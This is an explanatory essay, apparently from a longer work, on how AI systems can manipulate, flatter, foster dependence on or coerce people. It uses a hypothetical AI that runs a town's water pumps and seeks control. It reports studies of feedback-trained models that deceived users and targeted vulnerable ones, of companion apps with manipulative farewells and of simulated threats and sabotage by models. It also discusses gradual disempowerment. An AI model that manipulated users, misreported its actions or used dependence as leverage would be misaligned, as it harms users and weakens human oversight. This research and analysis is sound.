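An assistant that learns from its users' ratings has an incentive to manipulate those users, and it can learn to do so without anyone asking it to.

1. The assistant answers many people, and its answers vary a little by chance.
2. Users give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Their ratings depend on their mood and on what they can see, as well as on how good the answer was.
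3. Some of the chance variations flatter people, hide a failure or tell them what they hoped to hear. These tend to earn more approval.
4. Training makes answers like the approved ones more likely.
5. The developer repeats the cycle with the new model, whose answers now vary around a more flattering average.

Training can also teach a model to use this treatment only on people who respond to it. Suppose 2 per cent of users are easily led. They approve of 90 per cent of flattering answers and 40 per cent of honest ones, while everyone else approves of 30 per cent of flattering answers and 80 per cent of honest ones. A model that is always honest gets 79.2 per cent approval overall, one that always flatters gets 31.2 per cent, and one that flatters only the easily led gets 80.2 per cent. Training for the highest approval will favour the third model, even though it beats the honest one by only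 one percentage point. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would find nothing wrong in about 98 per cent of them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this behaviour in simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its maker had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users. Within a few rounds of training on the users' approval, the model was encouraging simulated therapy clients who wanted to take drugs or steal to do so. When a booking tool failed, it told customers that the booking had gone through. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated clients rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from cues in their background and treated the rest properly.

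The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues made safety examples up to three-quarters of the training data, with little benefit. They also used a second model to screen out harmful conversations. This stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk customers out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The manipulative models often scored the same as before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

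These users were simulated, and the researchers had written some of the settings to reward harmful replies. But a milder form of the behavior reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the training signal that limited flattery.

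### Experiments on people

Many tests of AI influence do not separate manipulation from honest argument. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts any significant shift of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation", so a model could score highly using only honest arguments. By that standard, six recent models succeeded in 82 to 99 per cent of cases.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people considered imaginary situations, such as choosing a product or dealing with a conflict. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants talked to an AI assistant that tried to help them. Others talked to one that secretly tried to steer them towards a harmful option, or to one that had the same hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics.

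In the emotional situations, people moved towards a harmful option in 42 per cent of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 13 per cent with the helpful one. In the financial situations, they did so in about 60 per cent of cases with the manipulative assistants, compared with 28 or 36 per cent with the helpful one (the paper gives both figures). Giving the assistant a list of tactics did not increase harmful shifts, so an operator might only need to give a model a bad goal. Most participants also found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial situations, 13 per cent of those who used the manipulative assistant without the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29 per cent of those who used the one with the tactics.

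The choices were hypothetical, and real money might have made people more careful. The experiment also had no assistant that openly argued for the harmful option, so it can't show how much of the effect came from hiding the goal and how much from the arguments themselves.

Google DeepMind ran a much larger test on its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. One group talked to a version of the model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another talked to a version with the same covert goal but instructions not to deceive or invent information. A third group read one-sided information cards instead. Afterwards, people could act on their views, for example by signing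 a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

The researchers separately measured how often the model tried to manipulate people and how often people changed. To count the attempts, a second AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), such as appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of replies when the first model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the covert goal.

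More attempts at manipulation did not reliably bring more success. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. On investment, the manipulative version did better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but not at reversing views or getting people to stake money. On health, it reversed more views than the version with only the covert goal, which was worse than the cards at strengthening views.

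One likely reason is that both versions argued a case, and ordinary argument may have accounted for most of the effect. That would fit the earlier finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that factual claims drive much of AI's persuasive effect. Some tactics may also backfire. Beliefs changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it attacked other groups or tried to make people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, though, and the model may have turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

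A developer therefore can't tell how dangerous a model is by counting tactics in its replies. Klenk also points out that the same words can be manipulative or innocent. "You promised to give it to me" may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Any benchmark that sorts text by tactic has this problem. For example, *CogManip* (2026) has rules for spotting 15 strategies, including "doubling down", in which a model refuses to admit a weakness that the user has pointed out. Counting tactics still has some value, because Akbulut and colleagues regard an attempt to get round someone's reasoning as a harm even if it fails. Measuring success has a different flaw, since it also counts people who were convinced by honest arguments.

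Participants in the studies above at least had the protection of knowing they were in a study. But in an experiment that ran for about four months from late 2024, University of Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on ChangeMyView without telling anyone. People use this Reddit forum to post an opinion and invite others to change it. Some comments were written in the voice of invented people, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their past posts.

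The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. They objected that members had never agreed to take part, that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and that nobody should test psychological manipulation on people who had come for a sincere discussion. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment for harm, and that telling people in advance would have spoiled the test. A draft reported that the AI succeeded three to six times as often as human commenters, but the researchers later decided not to publish, so this is weak evidence of how persuasive the comments were.

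The false identities also show the difference between a comment's argument and its supposed source, which the definitions can conflate. A comment may make a good argument but persuade readers because it seems to come from a trauma counsellor, who does not exist. By Tarsney's test, it might not manipulate a reader who would accept the argument after full reflection. It is plainly manipulative if manipulation means hidden influence or trickery, because readers gave weight to an experience that nobody had had.

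### How rules draw the line

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under certain conditions. The techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A second ban, with similar conditions about distorted behaviour and harm, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

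The law thus draws the line mainly by outcome, as Akbulut and colleagues note. The helpful default would be legal, and the one-sided briefing probably would be too, unless someone could show significant harm. Accidental flattery is harder to classify because the word "purposefully" suggests intent, while the phrase about effects does not require it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the law was still a draft, proposed that a systematic pattern of manipulation could count as purposeful without human-like reasoning behind it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess.

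AI companies differ on whether manipulation belongs among the gravest dangers. Google DeepMind added it to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to add to harm on a severe scale. In April 2025, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks and left it to its rules on how models behave and how customers may use them.

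Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes which methods of persuasion are acceptable, not how persuasive Claude may be. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and may appeal to emotion where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution also warns that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

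This would rule out the announced scare, because the fear is inaccurate, and it should discourage the one-sided briefing. It may do less about habits learned in training. Williams and colleagues let one of their manipulative models reason privately before replying. The model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the facts of the case. A model like that might readily disclose its mistaken reasons.

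## Emotional appeal and attachment

A feeling can change a resident's vote even if she learns nothing new about the handover. Fear keeps her thinking about blackouts instead of who could reverse the decision. Affection makes her read the system's promises more charitably, and guilt makes voting no unpleasant. Such a feeling is a fair reason for her vote if it is accurate and relevant, the two conditions in Anthropic's constitution. Fear of a real danger is accurate, but it is relevant only if the handover would reduce that danger.

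| Feeling | How the system could use it | When it is a fair reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | It describes a January night without heating | Blackouts are likely, and the handover would prevent them |
| Gratitude | It recalls the weeks it spent comforting her after a death | Rarely: she may owe it thanks, but not the water supply |
| Liking | It is funny and remembers her grandchildren's names | Only if its charm shows something about how it would run the pumps |
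| Flattery | It praises her grasp of the issue | The praise is true, and she had been underrating her own judgement |
| Guilt | It tells her that a no vote would hurt it | It can be hurt, and the vote would wrong it |
| Wish not to lose a companion | It tells her that their talks will end if the vote fails | They really would end, and the system didn't arrange this to put pressure on her |

Guilt is the hardest to judge because nobody knows whether an AI can be hurt.

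### Farewells on companion apps

Companion apps offer conversation with an AI friend or partner, and many earn more the longer people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies, so a companion can work without them.

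The researchers then tested five of these replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short farewell exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Companion's reply to a goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
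|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| It has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| It pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| It complains that it never got an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| It protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| It pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

People stayed longest when the app hinted that it had something left to tell them, and this put them off the app no more than a neutral goodbye did. A company that tracked only complaints would have no reason to remove the hint.

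Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The pushier replies made people angry enough to write back, but anger did not explain why they stayed longer. In a sample of people who kept writing, 75 per cent repeated that they were leaving and 43 per cent answered politely. One participant kept reassuring the chatbot after it said it was afraid of being left alone.

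Guilt explained none of the extra time. But these people had known the companion for at most 15 minutes, and guilt probably needs a longer relationship. The hint had the same effect after a 15-minute chat as after a 5-minute one, but that doesn't tell us much about its effect on someone who has had a companion for several years.

### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied attachment over a longer period in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Their trial, run by AISI and the University of Oxford, enrolled 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of the model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About half discussed personal matters and half discussed UK policy.

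The researchers varied how much the model acted as if it wanted a relationship with the person, including how much it joked, expressed emotion, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in them. They made the model warmer or colder by adding a steering vector, which is a list of numbers, to its internal activity. They used five settings, from cold and formal to very warm.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by roughly 3 points over the month, and people liked the cold versions more than they had at first. People also felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, especially with the warm versions.

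Attachment grew over the same month. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. This separation distress was 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week overall and faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI.

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money, but 44 per cent did it. Participants' odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, although the researchers had not assigned people to the two studies at random. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version.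 On average, though, they were not significantly more common with the warm versions than with the cold ones, because they were also fairly common with the coldest version.

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an activity gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a heavy smoker may crave cigarettes he barely enjoys. In the trial, 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and both increased for 45 per cent. The researchers estimate that one more person developed the mismatch for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The figure was one in 11 for people who also discussed personal matters instead of policy.

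The evidence on wanting is weaker than the evidence on liking. The researchers inferred wanting from sadness at the end of the week, but people can be sad that something is over without craving more of it. They also fixed the schedule of conversations, so they couldn't see whether people would have come back more often. However, people who had used the warm versions rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, which is closer to wanting. A single conversation had no detectable effect of this kind a month later.

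Attachment peaked at the moderately warm setting and was lower at the warmest one, perhaps because people found so much emotion from a machine off-putting. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already about halfway between the neutral setting and the moderately warm one.

The warm versions also made people see the AI as more like a friend, by 14 points on a scale from tool to friend. After a month, people's ratings of whether AI systems are really conscious and have feelings were also 5 points higher. An AI could therefore make its appeals to guilt seem fairer by talking warmly, without offering any evidence that it can be hurt.

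### Relief from loneliness

In the year before the trial, a third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support. There is good evidence that such use helps in the short term. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, college students who received a wellness companion reported better wellbeing than those who did not.

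The evidence for lasting benefit is weaker. In another experiment from the same review, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion, though the pairs of people had met briefly beforehand. In the four-week trial, warm versions of the AI improved people's mood slightly more than cold ones right after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, the warm and cold groups did not differ in emotional or social health. People who had discussed personal matters were 0.06 standard deviations worse off emotionally than those who had discussed policy, and no better off than people who had talked to the AI only once.

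These results can all be true, because the studies tested different things. The wellness app was built to improve wellbeing, and the researchers compared it with having no app. Llama was a general assistant, and the main comparisons were between versions of it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. But people whose friendships are already failing may be more likely to turn to a companion, so this link doesn't prove that companions cause the harm.

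### Flattery and judgement

Making Llama warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users or flatter them. When Kirk and colleagues tested it across a wider range of settings than they used with participants, its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37 per cent at the coldest setting to 89 per cent at the warmest.

Sycophancy is common in ordinary models too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In a set of Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. The Decoder describes one case in which a user asked GPT-4o whether it was wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. GPT-4o said no, praised the user's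 intention to clean up and blamed the park.

In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that expressed disapproval of what they had done. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, whether people thought the advice came from an AI or a human made no difference to their judgements, even though they trusted the AI less.

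The researchers had no neutral model for comparison, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. So part of the gap may have come from the disapproving model making people humbler. The experiments also can't show how sycophantic advice compares with no advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did make that comparison and got a more reassuring result. Their 1,500 participants made decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, with or without chatting to an AI. The AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for the option a person already leaned towards than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together than without the AI. In tasks with a right answer, the AI improved accuracy by 0.12 SD. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that the AI would push people further apart.

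This is probably because a slanted answer can still contain facts a person had missed, and because users have learned to discount some of the flattery. A version told to be even more sycophantic brought people together less, but did not drive them further apart than having no AI. The subject may also matter, since someone deciding how to split an investment has less pride at stake than someone deciding whether to apologise to a sister.

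Discounting is harder when the AI chooses the evidence, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically how this can make even a rational person overconfident. For example, someone trying to discover a rule about number sequences might guess "rising even numbers" when the true rule is "rising numbers". If an AI gives her only examples that fit her guess, such as 4, 8, 10, they all obey the true rule too. She grows more confident each time and never sees a sequence like 3, 8, 15, which would show that her guess is too narrow. In the paper's experiment, people who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first round and the third. This is the same problem as with the system's eight favourable facts about the water supply, except that here the AI selects evidence for what the person already believes.

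Sycophancy can also affect how people see their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults. Some discussed personal problems with a sycophantic model and others with a neutral one. By the end, users of the sycophantic model were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70, although they spent just as much time with other people. The researchers attribute this to the model making people feel almost as well understood as their friends did.

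Many people prefer AI models that flatter them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled models, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users trusted an objective assistant less than an ordinary one and rated it lower for respect. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so existing assistants may already flatter people about as much as people want.

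### From attachment to influence

A resident who grows attached to the system may spend more time with it, tell it more about herself, check its claims less and find it painful to disagree. Each of these could make her easier to influence. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) similarly suggests that an AI could use its rapport with someone, or what it has learned from the relationship, to persuade them more effectively. Researchers have measured some of the steps from attachment to influence, but not the whole process.

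Most of the evidence on time spent with AI is about intentions. People who had used warm or sycophantic models said they would come back. De Freitas and colleagues measured the extra time people actually spent, but it averaged under two minutes, and the participants had only just started using the companion.

There is better evidence that chatbots can get people to disclose personal information. In the four-week trial, people were 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal thoughts with the warm versions than with the cold ones. Regularly talking about personal matters had a larger effect, which grew from 4 points in the first week to 9 in the fourth. A chatbot can also draw out information from people who have no attachment to it. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports that 93 per cent of people gave personal details to one chatbot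 designed to elicit them and 97.5 per cent did so to another, compared with 24 per cent of those who filled in a form. It is an inference that disclosure then makes persuasion easier, and the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were little more persuasive when given a few facts about each person.

The claim that people check an AI's answers less when they are attached to it rests mainly on measures of trust. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' research often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", and those who saw the model as objective were more strongly affected by its flattery. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan and Verberne (2026) had an assistant argue against expert recommendations. People who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded and relied on it more, but making it warmer did not increase persuasion or reliance through trust. Trust may therefore matter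 even if friendliness doesn't create it.

Familiarity alone seems to do little to make an assistant more persuasive. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports a field experiment in which 3,160 Americans used an assistant for four weeks, and their trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. For some of them, the assistant then spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Their attitudes moved 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation in another group. The main obstacle was a lack of opportunity, since 40 per cent of the people the assistant was meant to persuade never had a conversation that mentioned the policy. The open conversation was with a separate chatbot in a survey, so the experiment can't show whether a familiar assistant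 that argued openly would persuade people more than an unfamiliar one. It also tested only a general assistant, and people may respond differently to a companion they would miss.

The most direct evidence may come from data that Kirk and colleagues have already collected. Each week, their participants also talked with the AI about a moral dilemma and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers plan to report separately whether the warm versions had more influence on these choices.

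Researchers have done the least testing on how much people lose by disagreeing with an AI, but one real case suggests that the loss can be large. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and the company temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts, of which 402 expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion. Others made practical complaints, for example that the change had disrupted their work. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that about 11 per cent of the discussion concerned collective action, including petitions. Some people will evidently campaign to keep an AI running because they are attached to it, though posts from a protest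 can't show how common this is among users.

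## Coercion, bargaining and dependence

The people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o were afraid of losing something they liked. A town that cannot run its pumps without an AI has far more to lose, so its residents may give in to the AI even if they don't like it or believe what it tells them.

### Threats and offers

Most philosophers who write about coercion start from an account that Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the slightly simplified version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, the system coerces Ruth into not voting against the handover if and only if:

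1. it aims to keep her from voting no;
2. it communicates something to her;
3. its message indicates that, if she votes no, it will bring about a consequence that makes voting no less attractive to her than not doing so;
4. she finds this credible;
5. she does not vote no;
6. part of her reason is to make that consequence less likely.

If Ruth votes no anyway, the system has only attempted coercion. Nozick's account also leaves out direct force. Under it, a system that locked the council's engineers out of the pumping station would not be coercing anyone, because it would not need anyone to make a choice. Some later philosophers, such as Scott Anderson, count force as coercion too. Their view suits an AI that runs machinery, since it may not need to threaten anyone.

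The third condition also fits many offers. A travel agent who books holidays only for customers who pay makes not paying less attractive. Nozick's answer is that a threat would leave someone worse off than a baseline, while an offer would leave them better off. Applying this means comparing the outcome the person likes less with the baseline. A robber's victim gets hurt if she keeps her money. People who keep their money don't normally get hurt, so the robber is threatening her. A customer who doesn't pay gets no holiday, which is normal, so the travel agent is making an offer.

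Suppose the council has paid the system to run every pump in the water supply for five years. As the contract ends, the system says it will stop running them unless the council gives it permanent control. Whether this is a threat or a refusal to keep offering a service depends on the baseline used to judge it.

| Baseline | What the town has on that baseline | The system's statement |
|---|---|---|
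| What usually happens | Running water, as on every day for five years | A threat |
| What the contract requires | No service after the last day | The end of an offer |
| What morality requires | Running water, if it is wrong to cut off a town whatever the contract allows | A threat |
| What the town would have if the system had not interfered | Its own working controls, if the system talked the council into scrapping them | A threat |

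Nozick thought that when the usual and the morally required course of events differ, the right baseline is the one the recipient prefers. In one of his examples, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does some task. This would be an offer if the baseline were the usual daily beating, but the slave prefers the morally required course, in which there are no beatings, so it is a threat. In another example, closer to the town's position, a drug dealer who has always charged an addict $20 a dose will now sell only if the addict also does an unpleasant favour. Morality may require the dealer not to supply the drug at all, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so this too is a threat, and by the same rule the system is threatening the town.

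If the baseline is the usual course of events, however, any seller who raises a price seems to be making a threat. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, replies that a higher price is merely unattractive if the buyer can do better elsewhere. Similarly, if another operator could take over the town's pumps the next morning, the system's ultimatum would be a bad deal but not a threat.

Philosophers disagree about whether it matters how someone came to have no alternative. Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers starvation wages on an island and stops the workers from building boats to leave. He calls this coercive because the employer is keeping them from something better. An employer who merely found them stranded and offered the same wages would be exploiting them, but not coercing them. Joan McGregor doesn't use a baseline. For her, the stronger party coerces the weaker if the weaker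 has nowhere else to go, the stronger can influence whether something terrible happens to them, and it takes advantage of this. Her test is easier to apply to an AI. Zimmerman's would require someone to work out whether the AI caused the council to scrap its controls or the council did it to save money, even though the town is equally stuck in both cases.

Developers can at least test for explicit threats. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports that models from several companies have made threats in simulated workplaces. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer do so in testing, though Anthropic still considers the problem unsolved. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other misconduct by leading models in simulations, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A test for threats would also miss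 a system that could get people to comply without making any.

### Power without a threat

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that one party's power over another is the other's dependence on it. On this account, the town's dependence on the system rises with how much residents want what it provides and falls with how easily they could get it elsewhere. Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance one side could overcome in the other, so it exists even if nobody makes a demand. A council that knows the system runs the pumps may quietly drop any plan that conflicts with the system's goals. By Nozick's definition, the system has not coerced the council, because it has not communicated anything.

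Suppose a firm uses an AI service for its orders, accounts and customer records, and replacing it with one just as good would cost £6 million. If the service demands something extra, the firm will give in as long as that costs it less than £6 million. The service could demand money, access to private files or a say in whom the firm hires.

Tuck School of Business' *Lock in* applies the same reasoning to a telephone customer who would have to spend $100 to switch companies. The company can overcharge that customer by a total of about $99 in today's money across all future bills. So the firm's limit should cover everything it expects to give up, now and later. A firm that looks at one demand at a time can lose much more, because an AI system could split a large demand into smaller ones. The firm might accept three demands of £4 million in a row, each cheaper than leaving, and end up £12 million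 worse off.

Suppose the service would also be £2 million worse off without the firm's business. If it can make one final demand and refuse to discuss it, it can still get nearly £6 million. But if the two sides bargain as equals, they split the benefit of staying together equally. A demand of *D* million pounds leaves the firm £(6 − *D*) million better off than if it had left, and the service £(2 + *D*) million better off than if it had lost the firm. These gains are equal when *D* is 2.

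| Stage | Firm's cost of leaving | Most it would accept | Demand if they bargain as equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First months | £1 million | £1 million | None: the firm gets £0.5 million off |
| Third year | £6 million | £6 million | £2 million |
| After the staff who knew the old system have gone | £20 million | £20 million | £9 million |

Leaving a supplier can easily cost more than the software did. Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, cites a study in which the total cost of installing one kind of business system was eleven times the price of the software, because of consultants, retraining and new equipment. Varian also explains that a supplier might start with a discount because companies compete hard for customers who will later find it difficult to leave, which is why a $150 printer takes $50 cartridges. The town should therefore expect very cheap early terms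 both from an ordinary company and from a system seeking control, and it can't tell from the price alone which one it is dealing with.

IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports a survey of 1,000 senior executives in early 2026, in which 71 per cent said that switching their main AI supplier or model would be difficult. For now, this dependence gives power to the companies that sell AI. An AI would hold that power only if it, rather than its maker, could decide to withdraw the service.

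Emerson's theory also implies four ways to reduce the imbalance. The town could reduce what it needs from the system, for instance by storing water. It could keep its own engineers and manual controls. It could make the system depend more on the town, or join with other towns so that the system cannot get from one what another refuses to give. A council may cut the engineers first, because paying them looks wasteful until they are needed.

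### Whole societies

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity as a whole could lose its bargaining power in this way. Governments and economies have served people partly because they needed people's work. Cultures that left their members unable to support themselves tended not to last. If AI does the work, states and companies need people less, and people become more dependent on AI. Losses in one area then lead to losses in others, since people with less money have less political influence and can do less to protect what they have left. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent even if no system attempts a takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts this kind of scenario with the older picture of an AI that rapidly seizes control.

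The main reply is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson accepts that people would lose their wages, but argues that some would still own the companies and machines, and that the income would go to them or to whoever taxed them. People would still have the money, so they would decide which films, news and ideas found a market. Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control while truthful AI advisers warned them what was happening. Davidson finds the argument convincing only if it assumes misaligned AI (AI that does not pursue what people want from it) or ends with a small group holding power. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes.

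Kulveit answers in *Also very rough response* that people who hold formal power may lose real power. Officials still collect Britain's taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how much they collect or where it goes. Likewise, an AI working in a government department may serve the department rather than the minister. Another commenter objects that kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were both executed, which looks more like an open takeover than a slow drift. They disagree largely about whether owners and officeholders will still control what they own or oversee when AI does all the work in between.

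Davidson's reply is less comforting when applied to a system like the town's, because that system has aims of its own and so already meets the condition he thinks the argument needs. And even if he is right that a few people keep their bargaining power, a resident who owns no shares loses hers.

The two also disagree about culture. Davidson assumes that people's wants will steer what AI produces. Kulveit argues that culture creates those wants, so whoever produces most of the culture shapes what people ask for. Davidson answers that people will own the AIs that produce culture. If Kulveit is right, dependence could eventually change what people value as well as what they put up with.

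### Whether coercion can change values

A threat on its own seems more likely to produce what Kelman called compliance, which should end when the threat does. The best-known supposed exception is Stockholm syndrome, in which captives come to side with their captors. The name comes from a bank robbery in Stockholm in August 1973. Nils Bejerot, a psychiatrist who advised the police, told the press that the hostages had bonded with the robbers. According to The Star's *QuickCheck* (2026), neither of the two main manuals of psychiatric diagnosis lists the condition, and a review in a psychiatric journal found that most of the evidence came from media reports. The encyclopedia entry *Stockholm syndrome* cites FBI records of more than 1,200 hostage incidents, in which 8 per cent of victims showed signs of it. Excluding victims who only resented the police lowers the figure to 5 per cent.

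One of the Stockholm hostages had a simpler explanation, insisting that getting on with the robbers was a rational way to stay alive, according to BBC Science Focus' *Does Stockholm Syndrome exist?*. If the syndrome is real, a few residents might become devoted to a system that threatened to cut off their water and then showed them small kindnesses. If the hostage was right, residents would be polite to the system while it ran the pumps and stop soon afterwards. Hostage cases are a poor guide in one respect, since few last nearly as long as a town's dependence on its water supply.

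Psychoanalysts had described something similar decades earlier. In 1933 Sándor Ferenczi wrote that abused children, in extreme fear, may go into a trance-like state and automatically copy the person hurting them. Simply Psychology's *Identification with the Aggressor* explains that Anna Freud took up the idea in 1936 as "identification with the aggressor", a defence against anxiety. In her version the child takes on some features of the person it fears. *Anna Freud Ferenczi e L'Identificazione con L'Aggressore* notes that she also treated this as an early stage in the development of the superego, Freud's term for a person's internal moral standards.

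Ferenczi's version would apply only to townspeople whom the system had terrified, and perhaps only to children. Anna Freud's could apply more widely. Residents who feared the system might begin to judge their neighbours by its standards, reporting those who waste water and despising the council for having been so disorganised. If these standards outlasted the fear, coercion would have produced values that people held as their own. But the idea comes from treating patients, not from experiments, and in experiments with children, mild threats changed what the children wanted more than severe ones did. Adults who fear a pump controller are also in a very different position from a child who depends on a violent parent for everything.

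Emerson argued that meeting a powerful party's demands is painful when they conflict with one's values, and that people can reduce the pain by changing those values. He called this cost reduction and thought it might explain identification with the aggressor. It requires only a relationship that someone cannot or will not leave, not terror. But it solves very little, because the person remains just as dependent. A resident who stops caring about self-government, for example, finds the system's current demand easier to bear but has no defence against the next one.

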